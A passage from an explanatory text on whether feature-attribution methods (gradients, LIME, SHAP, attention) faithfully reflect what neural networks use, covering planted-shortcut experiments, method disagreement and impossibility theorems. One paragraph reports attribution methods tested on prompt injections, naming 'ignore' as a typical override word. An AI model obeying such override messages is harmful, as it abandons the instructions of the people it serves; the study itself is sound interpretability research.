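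*Making Sense of Dependence* prefers deletion because it starts from the original image, so its inputs stay close to the real one for at least the first few steps. This addresses the out-of-distribution problem during those steps, but it doesn't help with interactions such as negation. For "not good film", deletion gives the wrong order and insertion gives the right one.

The two measures for text can also conflict. In DeYoung and colleagues' results, the gradient had higher comprehensiveness than attention on all seven datasets, but attention had better sufficiency on five of them, by small margins of at most 0.015. On a dataset of claims to be checked against sources, the gradient had better comprehensiveness than random scores but slightly worse sufficiency. Shanklin and colleagues proved that published measures can rank explanations in opposite orders, and these results show that this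 happens in practice.

*On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) proposes Meta-Rank, a benchmark that compares methods across several settings. This makes a ranking less dependent on a single network or dataset, but it can't remove a bias that all the settings share. In 2026, Sarpong and Commey wrote that evaluations on the same benchmarks still lead to incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

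### Why agreement between methods proves little

Researchers sometimes skip the removal test and compare two explanation methods, as Jain and Wallace did when they correlated attention weights with gradients. Similar word rankings can seem to support both methods. *Order in the Court* (2021), whose subtitle describes explanation methods as "prone to disagreement", examines this practice.

Agreement between methods would be good evidence if they made independent errors, but many of them are closely related. For "not good film", the gradient matches SmoothGrad exactly, and SHAP matches Integrated Gradients if both use the empty text as baseline. The two pairs disagree about "good", but neither is wrong, because each correctly computes a different quantity.

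Methods can also agree on a misleading answer. For example, the gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP can all rank "film" first when they explain the raw score of a single class, even though the word has no effect on the decision.

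## How do the methods score when the true reasons are known?

To know one of a network's reasons in advance, experimenters plant a feature that predicts the label in the training data, train the network, and confirm that its decisions depend on the feature. They then check whether an explanation method ranks that feature first. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested the reverse case with an image network that could not use the bottom of a picture.

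The confirmation step is essential because a network that can predict the label without the planted feature may not use it, and a faithful explanation should then not mark it as important.

### Planted words in text classifiers

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted artificial tokens in three text collections: single sentences from film reviews (SST2), full IMDb reviews, and Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or harmless. They copied some of the texts, inserted the tokens at random positions, and let the tokens alone determine the label of each copy. They used three rules:

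- **Single token:** "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

Networks trained on the mixed data reached at least 99.7% accuracy on new texts with planted tokens, compared with 50% for networks trained only on the original data. The other words in these texts therefore don't help to predict the label, so a network that relied on them would have made mistakes.

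We score each method by precision, the share of its top-ranked words that are planted tokens, using the top word for the first rule and the top two for the others. For "not good film", the two correct words are "not" and "good". If we rank words by how strongly they count towards a negative review, the gradient has a precision of 1. LIME with its default settings also has a precision of 1, because its +0.70 for "film" counts against that class. SHAP with the empty-text baseline gives "good" and "film" 0 each, so its score depends on how we break the tie. In the one-head transformer example, attention ranks "film" first and "not" second, so its precision is 0.5.

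The table averages results over the three text collections. Each setting had only one trained BERT and one trained LSTM, so small differences mean little.

| Method | BERT, single | BERT, context | BERT, ordered | LSTM, single | LSTM, context | LSTM, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, vector length | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
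| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

The length of the gradient identified the tokens in the rule almost perfectly on BERT, but on the LSTM it found only about half of them when the rule involved two tokens. Gradient times input did much better on the LSTM than on BERT. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy.

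The ranking also changed with the rule. On the LSTM, three methods found the planted token every time when the rule used a single token. When the rule also depended on context, one of the three, gradient times input, fell behind the other two, and its precision on long IMDb reviews was only 0.35. A test with one planted word therefore can't show which method is best at finding more complicated shortcuts.

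Two versions of the same method can differ more in score than two different methods. A network represents each word by a list of numbers, so the gradient contains many slopes per word, which must be combined into one score. On BERT, treating the slopes as a vector and taking its length worked far better than taking their mean, presumably because positive and negative slopes cancel in the mean. For Integrated Gradients on SST2, replacing BERT's mask-token baseline with its padding token lowered precision on ordered pairs from 0.71 to 0.14.

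LIME's scores also depended on its settings. On the toxicity comments, increasing the number of altered copies from 100 to 1,000 raised its precision for single tokens on BERT from 0.67 to 0.98. On SST2, its precision for the context rule was 0.88 when it replaced words with the "unknown word" token, but 0.62 when it used the mask token, which BERT had not seen while training on the task.

### Images with random labels

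Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, forced networks to use a planted feature by making all the other features less predictive of the label. They kept each original label with probability r and flipped it otherwise, then planted a feature that matched the new label. A network that ignores this feature has an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). When r = 0.5, this limit is 50%, so a network with 95% accuracy must rely almost entirely on the planted feature.

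Researchers trained 100 ResNet-34 image classifiers on pairs of similar bird species with random labels. They altered part of the images in one class by blurring it, changing its brightness or hue, or adding noise or a watermark. For the 70% of networks with over 95% accuracy, they measured how much of each saliency map's total absolute value fell inside the altered region. This share should be close to 100%.

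None of the methods (gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) reached that consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% when the region covered 40% of the image, where a random map would score about 40%. The measure is strict because small values scattered over the other 60% of the pixels can add up and lower the score, even if the map's brightest area is in the right place.

As a network becomes more accurate during training, it must rely more on the planted feature, so the share of attribution on that feature should rise. It rose consistently only for SHAP with watermarks. SHAP was also better at finding conspicuous watermarks than faint ones, although users need the most help with faint ones. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. A network can base a decision on a watermark's absence, but to show this, the map has to highlight a place where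 there is nothing to see.

### Attention on the decisive words

Zhou and colleagues also assigned random labels to beer reviews, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and "a" in negative ones. An LSTM classifier with an attention layer learned to predict the labels with over 97% accuracy. The articles were the only useful evidence, but they received 8.6% of the attention, close to their 7.9% share of the words. Over 11 training runs, they received an average of 10.3% of the attention.

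In a second experiment, only the articles in one half of each review were informative. When the informative articles were in the first half, they made up 4.1% of the words and received 15.9% of the attention on average. But the standard deviation across runs was 25.7 percentage points. One network attended only to the informative articles, while others showed no such pattern.

As in the 2019 experiments, the share is probably low largely because the LSTM mixes information from different words, so every hidden state after the first few articles can contain the answer. The low share is still strong evidence against reading such a heatmap as a list of important words, but this evidence comes only from recurrent classifiers.

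Rationale models, which first select some words and then classify the text from those words alone, did much better when all the articles were informative. With one exception, they selected the articles almost perfectly. But in the second experiment, they sometimes selected uninformative articles and missed informative ones, especially when the researchers trained the selector by reinforcement learning.

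### Networks with deliberate bugs

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) introduced several kinds of fault into image classifiers and tested whether 15 attribution methods would reveal them. For the first fault, they trained a network on birds pasted onto skies and dogs pasted onto bamboo forests. The network classified backgrounds without any animals with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to use the background.

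They compared each saliency map with an ideal map that highlighted only the background. On a measure of visual similarity where 1 means identical, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad scored below 0.08. They then adjusted the ideal map using each method's own map of the background without an animal. All scores rose to between 0.78 and 0.98, and VarGrad's was the highest. The second comparison mainly tests whether a method treats the background the same way with and without the animal, so it is weaker evidence that the map is correct.

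Zhou and colleagues also dispute the supposed right answer. They trained a network on the same data and found that it could classify the images from the background alone, from the animal alone, or from both. The 97% accuracy shows that the background was sufficient, but not that the network ignored the animals. A faithful map might therefore highlight both. Putting dogs in front of skies would have shown which cue the network followed when the two conflicted.

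To test another fault, Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training images. They compared the map for a mislabelled image with the map for the same image from a network trained with the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so the maps would not help anyone find the wrong labels. The maps may still be faithful, because a network can use the same part of a bird whether it was trained to label the image a bird or a dog.

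They also randomised the upper layers of a VGG-16 network, and again the maps from guided backpropagation and several related methods hardly changed. Binder and colleagues' objections to the original randomisation test also apply here. In another test, they gave clothing images to networks trained on other kinds of pictures. The maps often looked like those from a network trained on clothing, but for most methods the pixel rankings were almost uncorrelated. A user who only looked at the maps could easily miss that the network had been trained on a different kind of image.

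### Trigger words in recent language models

The networks in these experiments are small and old by current standards. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) applied the idea to recent language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. He planted the dependence in the instructions rather than the training data, telling the model to classify a routine medical note as needing immediate care if it contained an arbitrary code word, such as "velvet".

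Without the rule, the model gave "immediate" a probability below 2%. With one trigger present, the probability was about 98%, and deleting the trigger reduced it to below 1%. Delaunay scored the explanations only where the model had followed the rule. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, followed it in 33.7% of cases, and the larger ones in 88.4% to 96.5%. The table shows precision over four models, with 22 to 28 tests per row.

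| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trigger | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Either of two triggers | 0.714 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Any of three triggers | 0.643 | 0.571 | 1.000 | 0.405 |
| Both of two triggers | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.231 |
| One trigger and an inactive decoy | 0.958 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

Leave-one-out can miss redundant features. Suppose a model's score is 1 if any of three triggers is present and 0 otherwise, and the text contains all three. Deleting one leaves the score at 1, so leave-one-out gives each trigger 0. SHAP gives each of them 1/3, because whichever one is added first raises the score from 0 to 1.

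If LIME weights all subsets equally, the average score is 1 with a given trigger and 3/4 without it, so the trigger's coefficient is 1/4. As the kernel narrows, the coefficient falls towards 0, and sampling noise can then rank other words above the triggers. KernelSHAP puts much more weight on nearly empty texts, where a single trigger determines the score.

Even correct SHAP values cannot show whether one trigger would have been enough. With two triggers, each gets 1/2 under both an "either" rule and a "both" rule. To distinguish them, we can calculate

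v(both) − v(first) − v(second) + v(neither)

which is −1 for "either" and +1 for "both". Delaunay used an averaged version of this difference. With three redundant triggers, it recovered the right pairs and the right sign in 57.1% of cases when applied to probabilities and 89.3% when applied to log odds. Log odds help because a probability near 1 can hardly rise any further when another trigger is added. For the "both" rule, probabilities worked slightly better, with 100% compared with 92%.

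The experiment left out gradient methods because commercial versions of these models return only probabilities. It therefore can't show whether the gradient's success on BERT extends to these models.

### Removal scores for the same kind of model

Delaunay also ran ordinary removal tests on the smallest model, without a planted rule. The table gives results for synthetic emergency-room notes, classified into three levels of urgency. Higher scores are better, except for deletion. The last column shows how many of the top-ranked words came from sentences describing serious clinical signs, for correctly classified notes only.

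| Method | Comprehensiveness | Deletion | Insertion | Words from clinical signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.433 | 0.197 | 0.808 | 0.551 |
| LIME | 0.464 | 0.152 | 0.830 | 0.500 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.453 | 0.122 | 0.840 | 0.483 |
| Random ranking | 0.056 | 0.561 | 0.502 | 0.325 |

LIME and KernelSHAP scored better than leave-one-out on all three removal measures, and far better than a random ranking. On another task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, they again scored better on comprehensiveness and deletion, but leave-one-out scored best on insertion.

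These scores are weaker evidence than the trigger experiment because nobody established which words the model used. LIME and KernelSHAP also have the same built-in advantage in removal tests as RISE. The removal method also affects the scores. On the sentence task, KernelSHAP's comprehensiveness fell from 0.658 to 0.584 when a mask placeholder replaced the removed words.

Leave-one-out ranks first in the last column, but that doesn't settle which method is most faithful either, because the column measures whether the highlighted words are the ones a doctor should use. The model classified only 63.7% of the notes correctly, and it may well have relied on other words, even in the notes it got right. The removal scores do show that LIME and KernelSHAP can predict much of the model's response to deletions, which is useful to anyone who needs those predictions.

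### Do these results carry over to natural features?

The main objection to planted evidence is that real networks use subtler features than an artificial token or a watermark. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* acknowledges that other shortcuts might give different results, and *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that current evaluations might not transfer to real-world use. The objection is valid when a method succeeds, because some successes didn't even carry over from one planted feature to another. LIME always found the trigger when there was only one, but it found only 57% of the triggers when there were three redundant ones, and redundancy is common in ordinary text.

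Delaunay also tested the methods on prompt injections, which are messages that try to override a model's instructions. He measured precision as the share of top-ranked words that were typical attack words, such as "ignore". KernelSHAP's precision was 0.087 and leave-one-out's was 0.328, although KernelSHAP had found every planted trigger in the same model. Either KernelSHAP missed words that the model used, or the model recognised the attacks by other words. Without planted evidence, we can't tell which.

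Some natural shortcuts resemble the planted ones. Bastings and colleagues cite studies of BERT classifiers trained on IMDb in which, if a review contained an explicit rating such as "3 out of 10", the rest of the text had little effect on the classifier's decision. That decision also depends on several words in a particular order, so the ordered-pair test is relevant. The test is much less informative about shortcuts such as grammatical patterns, which a list of highlighted words could hardly convey anyway.

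Failures are more informative. If a method misses a feature that determines every label, there is little reason to expect it to find a weaker one in a similar network. But failures also depend on the setting. The gradient missed about half of the two-token shortcuts on the LSTM and almost none on BERT. The beer reviews were also unusual because they contained many grammatical articles, any of which could reveal the label, so attention might do better when a single word determines the label.

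Theory suggests that failures are not limited to artificial data. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves that, for complete and linear methods such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two models can have the same attributions but respond in arbitrarily different ways to changes in the input. For example, a feature can get an attribution of zero even when the output is sensitive to it, as "good" can in "not good film".

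Zhou and colleagues recommend a trial run before analysing a real network. Developers would first train a network that must use a known feature, then check whether their chosen method highlights it. Passing wouldn't prove that the method works on the real network, but failing would be a good reason to choose another method or other settings. The results so far show how much depends on the setting:

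| Method | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, vector length | Planted tokens, BERT | Precision 0.95–0.99 |
| Gradient, vector length | Planted tokens, LSTM | Precision 0.51–0.77 |
| Gradient × input | Planted tokens, BERT | Precision 0.43–0.45 |
| Gradient × input | Planted tokens, LSTM | Precision 0.60–1.00 |
| Integrated Gradients | Planted tokens, BERT | Precision 0.57–0.80 |
| Integrated Gradients | Planted tokens, LSTM | Precision 0.78–1.00 |
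| LIME | Planted tokens, BERT and LSTM | Precision 0.75–1.00 |
| LIME | Language models, one trigger / any of three | Precision 1.000 / 0.571 |
| Leave-one-out | Language models, one trigger / any of three | Precision 1.000 / 0.643 |
| KernelSHAP | Language models, all trigger rules | Precision 1.000 |
| SHAP | Altered bird images, ResNet-34 | 69% of attribution in 40% of the image |
| Attention | Decisive articles, LSTM | 10.3% of attention on 7.9% of words |
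| 15 attribution methods | Planted backgrounds, image network | Most maps partly matched the background, but the right answer is disputed |
| 15 attribution methods | Mislabelled training images | Maps almost the same with right and wrong labels |

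## Why do the methods disagree, and can one of them be best?

Except in experiments with planted evidence, users have no known correct explanation to check a method against, so many run several methods on the same prediction and compare the results. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

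The interviewees said two explanations disagreed if they had different top features, put them in a different order or gave them opposite signs. One had seen two explanations of a loan refusal, one counting a past bankruptcy towards the refusal and the other against it. All but one thought the numbers themselves can't be compared across methods, since a LIME coefficient and a SHAP value measure different things.

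Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also hold the same rank in both. For "not good film" with k = 2, the gradient ranks "not" first and "good" second, while attention in the one-head transformer ranks "film" first and "not" second. Their feature agreement is 0.5 and their rank agreement is 0.

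They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods on defendants' records, loan applications, news sentences and photographs. For an LSTM that sorted news sentences by topic, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 on the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP, which both ranked the same set of image regions, had a rank correlation of 0.90, while Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which ranked single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001. The methods tended to disagree more when there were more features.

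In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners each saw five pairs of explanations for a network that rated defendants' risk of reoffending. When the explanations conflicted, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0%. Their most common reasons were that a method had better theory or was more recent (33%), that its explanation matched their intuition (32%), and that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). The explanation that best matches intuition is the most plausible one, but it may not be the most faithful.

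The paper also reports that 86% of responses described arbitrary rules or no method for resolving disagreements. That figure comes from only 14 people, those who had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven had personal rules such as using a favourite method, five had no answer, and two proposed measuring fidelity.

### One procedure, different neighbourhoods

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, trace the disagreement to a common procedure. They show that eight popular methods all fit a linear function g to the model f around an input x₀. The methods differ in the neighbourhood, meaning the altered inputs they consider, and in the loss, meaning how they measure the misfit. The best fit is

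g* = arg min E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

where ξ is a random change to the input and ℓ is the loss. LIME, KernelSHAP and leave-one-out switch features off and use a squared error. The gradient methods change the input continuously and compare slopes:

ℓ = ‖∇f − ∇g‖²

A linear function has the same slopes everywhere, so the one that best matches a collection of slopes, measured by average squared distance, uses their mean. If the neighbourhood is Gaussian noise around the input, the best fit is therefore SmoothGrad, which becomes the plain gradient as the noise shrinks. If the neighbourhood is the straight line from zero to the input, the best fit gives Integrated Gradients, and the result becomes gradient times input as the line shrinks towards the input.

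This explains a pattern that Krishna and colleagues found in tabular data. The gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other.

Some of that disagreement remains even when the model is linear. Suppose the model is 2a + b and the input is a = 1, b = 5. The gradient is 2 for a and 1 for b, which ranks a first. Gradient times input gives 2 for a and 5 for b, which ranks b first, as do SHAP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. Both answers describe the model exactly. The gradient shows the effect of increasing each feature by one unit, while the other methods show how much each feature contributed compared with zero.

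Han and colleagues argue that an explanation of a linear model should recover the model's weights. They therefore recommend SmoothGrad, the gradient or a modified form of Integrated Gradients for continuous data, and LIME, KernelSHAP or leave-one-out for on/off features. Recovering the weights is a sensible check, but a user who wants contributions relative to zero would be right to prefer the values 2 and 5.

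### All the answers for "not good film"

The table lists the methods' values for the toy classifier, f = 2g − 4ng. The last row is for a different model, the one-head transformer, which gives the full text the same score.

| Method | Where it examines the model | "not" | "good" | "film" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient × input, SmoothGrad | At or around the full text | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| Leave-one-out | Full text and texts lacking one word | −4 | −2 | 0 |
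| LIME, equal weights | All eight texts | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| LIME, σ = 1 | All eight, with more weight on fuller texts | −2.92 | −0.92 | 0 |
| LIME, default text settings | Altered texts only, never the full text | −2.34 | −0.34 | +0.70 |
| SHAP, empty-text baseline | All eight texts | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| SHAP, interventional | Absent words drawn from background texts | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| SHAP, conditional | Background texts that match the known words | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.67 |
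| Integrated Gradients from the empty text | Line from the empty to the full text | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients from "good film" | Line from "good film" to the full text | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| LRP, basic rule | Inside the network | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| LRP, positive contributions only | Inside the network | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weights | Inside the one-head transformer | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Most of the differences arise because each word's effect in the toy formula depends on how much of the other word is present. Adding "good" changes the score by 2 − 4p, where p is how much of "not" is present, and adding "not" changes it by −4q, where q is how much of "good" is present. The gradient and leave-one-out keep the other word in place, so p and q are both 1, which gives −2 for "good" and −4 for "not". LIME with equal weights, SHAP with the empty-text baseline and Integrated Gradients from the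 empty text all evaluate the model with the other word half present on average, so p and q are 0.5, which gives 0 for "good" and −2 for "not". LIME with σ = 1 gives more weight to texts that keep more of the words, which raises p and q to 0.73.

In interventional SHAP, p and q are both 0.75, because an "absent" word still occurs in half the background texts. This gives slopes of −3 and −1, which the method then halves because it compares each word with a background that already contains it half the time. Integrated Gradients with "good film" as the baseline gives "good" 0 because the word doesn't change between the baseline and the input. Conditional SHAP and LIME with default settings give "film" a nonzero value because, in their altered texts, its presence is correlated with that of other words.

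The framework by Han and colleagues doesn't cover every method in the table. It sets absent features to zero, whereas SHAP with background data fits its linear approximation to a different function, the model's average output over the background texts. The value function is therefore a further choice, along with the neighbourhood and the loss. Han and colleagues also exclude LRP, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. Methods that alter the backward pass, such as LRP, can give different attributions for two networks that compute the same function. The framework also doesn't cover attention weights, because they don't approximate the model's output.

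### No explanation fits every neighbourhood

Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case loss over all inputs that any function of the permitted simple kind can achieve. However well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its loss reaches at least d in some other neighbourhood. One such neighbourhood stretches from x₀ to the input where the explanation is most wrong.

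We can calculate d for the toy classifier, using absolute error as the loss. Any linear formula's predictions for "not good" and the empty text must have the same sum as its predictions for "not" and "good". The true scores add up to −2 for the first pair and 2 for the second, so the four errors must total at least 4, and at least one of them must be 1 or more. LIME's equal-weights surrogate, 1 − 2n, reaches this limit, with an error of exactly 1 on all eight texts. The leave-one-out surrogate, 4 − 4n − 2g, is right on six texts but wrong by 4 on the two that contain neither "not" nor "good".

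Neither surrogate is better in general. The leave-one-out version suits an editor who will delete one word, and the other suits someone who wants a rough guide to all fragments. The theorem rules nothing out when the model is linear, because d is then 0.

The same reasoning applies to tests of explanations, because the design of a test largely determines which kind of method does best. Han and colleagues took a network that predicts life expectancy and altered the features that each method ranked lowest. If a ranking is good, this should barely change the output. LIME, KernelSHAP, leave-one-out, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input did best when they set the features to zero, but SmoothGrad and the gradient did best when they added Gaussian noise instead.

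*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree more, and the developer can set how much disagreement to allow. This training may favor models that behave more linearly near their inputs, which could make them easier to explain. But it cannot settle a disagreement about an existing model, and two methods can both be misleading even when they agree.

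### When attributions are no better than guessing

The no-free-lunch theorem allows the bad neighbourhood to lie far from the input, where a user may not care. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues prove a stronger result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, which concerns the immediate surroundings of the input. It applies to methods with two properties:

- **Complete:** the attributions add up to f(x) minus the model's average output over the baseline distribution.
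- **Linear:** if the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

Interventional SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients for sufficiently smooth models. The user wants to know how the output responds when feature j moves within a distance δ of its actual value and the other features stay fixed. There are two candidate behaviours, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". The theorem has two conditions:

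- Feature j can take values beyond this interval, and the baseline distribution gives some of them a positive probability.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions that follow either behaviour inside the interval and continue in straight pieces outside it. Ordinary ReLU networks meet this condition when the behaviours themselves consist of straight pieces.

Any rule for choosing between the two behaviours from the attributions alone then satisfies

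specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The rule's specificity is its lowest probability of being right across all models with the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is the equivalent for models with the second. A coin toss scores 0.5 on both, and no rule can guarantee better.

Loan models with one feature, income, show how the proof works. The applicant's income is 5 (in tens of thousands), the baseline is 0, and each model's output is linear between the points in the table.

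| Income | 0 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, model A | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Score, model B | 0 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Completeness forces the attribution to be 3 − 0 = 3 for both models, yet a higher income would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B. If a rule gives the answer "rises" with probability t when the attribution is 3, it is right with probability t for model A and 1 − t for model B, and these add up to 1. The general proof does the same for any two behaviours by keeping the function fixed near the input and changing its slope farther away until the attribution has the desired value.

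Even without a guarantee for every possible model, the methods might work better on trained networks than on these constructions. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. For changes of up to 10% of one feature's range, they measured how well each method showed whether raising the feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular tasks, but on images every method was close to guessing.

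The theorem shows that completeness and linearity, which SHAP and Integrated Gradients both satisfy, don't help with questions about local changes. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly describe it as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. The theorem also assumes continuous features, so it doesn't directly cover words that are either present or absent.

### Asking the model directly

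In the loan example, the applicant can answer the question by running the model once more with an income of 6. The gradient also gives the right answer, +1 for model A and −1 for model B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably detects whether the output is sensitive to small enough changes in a feature.

For larger changes, they analyse a test that runs the model at n random values of the feature and reports a dependence if the output moves. Suppose the output never changes more than L times as fast as the feature, and that within a range δ it either stays constant or moves by at least ε. The test then never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real dependence with probability

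1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, a 5% range for the feature and a 1% change in the output, five runs are enough to detect 92% of dependences. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of features that can change together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues need about 20,000 runs to detect over 90%.

Direct queries work because the user has specified a feature, a range and a size of effect. They are less useful to someone who doesn't yet know what to ask. An attribution can help that person choose which feature to test, although it can't replace the test.

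### How much does an explanation rule out?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask what a user with no particular question in mind learns from an explanation. The user knows that the model belongs to some class of functions and has seen its prediction for one input. Given the explanation, the user can also rule out functions that match this prediction but would have produced a different explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if the remaining set of functions is less complex than the set before the explanation. They measure complexity by Rademacher complexity, which reflects how well the functions in a set can fit random noise. Ruling out a few functions is not enough if the remaining set can fit noise just as well.

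By this definition, many popular explanations are uninformative unless the class is restricted:

| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Differentiable functions in general | Functions with small slopes and low curvature |
| Counterfactual (a changed input with a different outcome) | Differentiable functions in general | Functions with a limit on how fast they change |
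| SHAP, anchors | Decision trees in general | Decision trees of small depth |

The result for gradients holds because a slope describes the function at a single point, and a differentiable function can bend arbitrarily sharply right next to that point. If the function's slopes and curvature are limited, the slope at one point also constrains the values nearby.

The toy classifier illustrates the idea, although it is too small for the theorem to apply to it. The model −2n gives the full text the same score (−2) and the same SHAP values (−2, 0 and 0) as the toy classifier. A user who sees only these numbers can't tell whether "good" affects the score. The numbers do settle the question if the user already knows that the model is a simple sum of word weights, because then only −2n fits them.

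Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations of single predictions give no tangible information about complex black-box models. This is fair if the user hopes to learn how the model behaves more widely, but too strong if the question is narrow, since a gradient shows how the output responds to a very small change in the input. Günther and colleagues suggest that developers could disclose how simple or robust the model is, or provide an explanation and certify that it is valid for a whole region around the input.

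*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) claims that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when features are strongly correlated. If "film" always occurs with "not", for example, two models could be equally accurate even though one relies on "film" and the other on "not". If retraining replaces one model with the other, a faithful ranking has to change too.

### Explanations owed to someone

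A developer who gets conflicting explanations can investigate further, but an applicant usually receives only one, from the organisation that made the decision. Besides the US rule on refused credit, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. According to Günther and colleagues, a 2022 study by Bordt and colleagues found that post-hoc explanations fail to serve their purpose in many legal contexts.

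One problem is that the organisation can choose the method. Suppose the toy classifier scores loan applications and "good" stands for a protected characteristic. Leave-one-out gives it −2, so the applicant would have scored higher without it. SHAP with the empty baseline gives it 0. A lender who wants to hide the model's reliance on this characteristic can report the SHAP value, which is correctly calculated. The choice can also matter in practice. In the study by Krishna and colleagues, one participant noticed that gradient times input gave weight only to age and race, and took this as a possible sign of biased data.

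Dishonest developers can also build models that mislead post-hoc methods.

Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that current local methods could be appropriate under the AI Act. They are computer scientists judging a law whose interpretation is still in dispute, but they reasonably demand that an explanation depend on the actual model and that someone be able to verify or contest it. A statement such as "with an income of 60,000, the model would have approved the loan" meets this demand better than a list of attributions, because an auditor with access to the model can check it with a single run. The auditor also needs to be able to run other cases, because the lender can choose which statement to make.

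### Reporting the choices

In response to these problems, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attributions. They claim that "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", so they ask researchers to state the assumptions behind their results. They group these assumptions into five choices, each of which changes a number in the running example.

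| Choice | What to state | Effect on "not good film" |
|---|---|---|
| Value function | What the model outputs when some words are unknown | SHAP gives "film" 0 with the interventional version and −0.67 with the conditional one |
| Reference | What the input is compared with | Integrated Gradients gives "not" −2 from the empty text and −4 from "good film" |
| Path | The route from the reference to the input | "Good" gets 0 on a straight line from the empty text, but −2 if "not" is added first |
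| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs count, and how much | LIME gives "not" −2 with equal weights and close to −4 with a very narrow kernel |
| Conservation rule | How each layer divides the score among its inputs | LRP gives "good" −2 with the basic rule and 0 with positive contributions only |

A report should also state whether it explains the raw score of one class or the difference between the scores of two classes. For the running example, an adequate report might state that the values are exact SHAP values for the difference between the positive and negative scores, with the empty text as the baseline. It should add that the 0 for "good" doesn't mean the model ignores the word.

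With this information, another researcher who has the model can recompute the values and see how much they depend on the baseline. An applicant without access to the model can't do this. A lender could also complete the checklist honestly after picking the most convenient method.

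## Are networks built to be interpretable faithful by construction?

A lender can pick a convenient explanation only when the explanation is separate from the model, and Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, proposes removing that separation. She argues that an explanation matching the model on every input would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any shorter explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user can't tell which. *Grad-CAM* makes a similar point but accepts an approximation. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions call for models that a person can read in full.

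She adds that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs but name the wrong features. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear formula to COMPAS's reoffending scores, and the formula depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so COMPAS could have produced those scores without using race.

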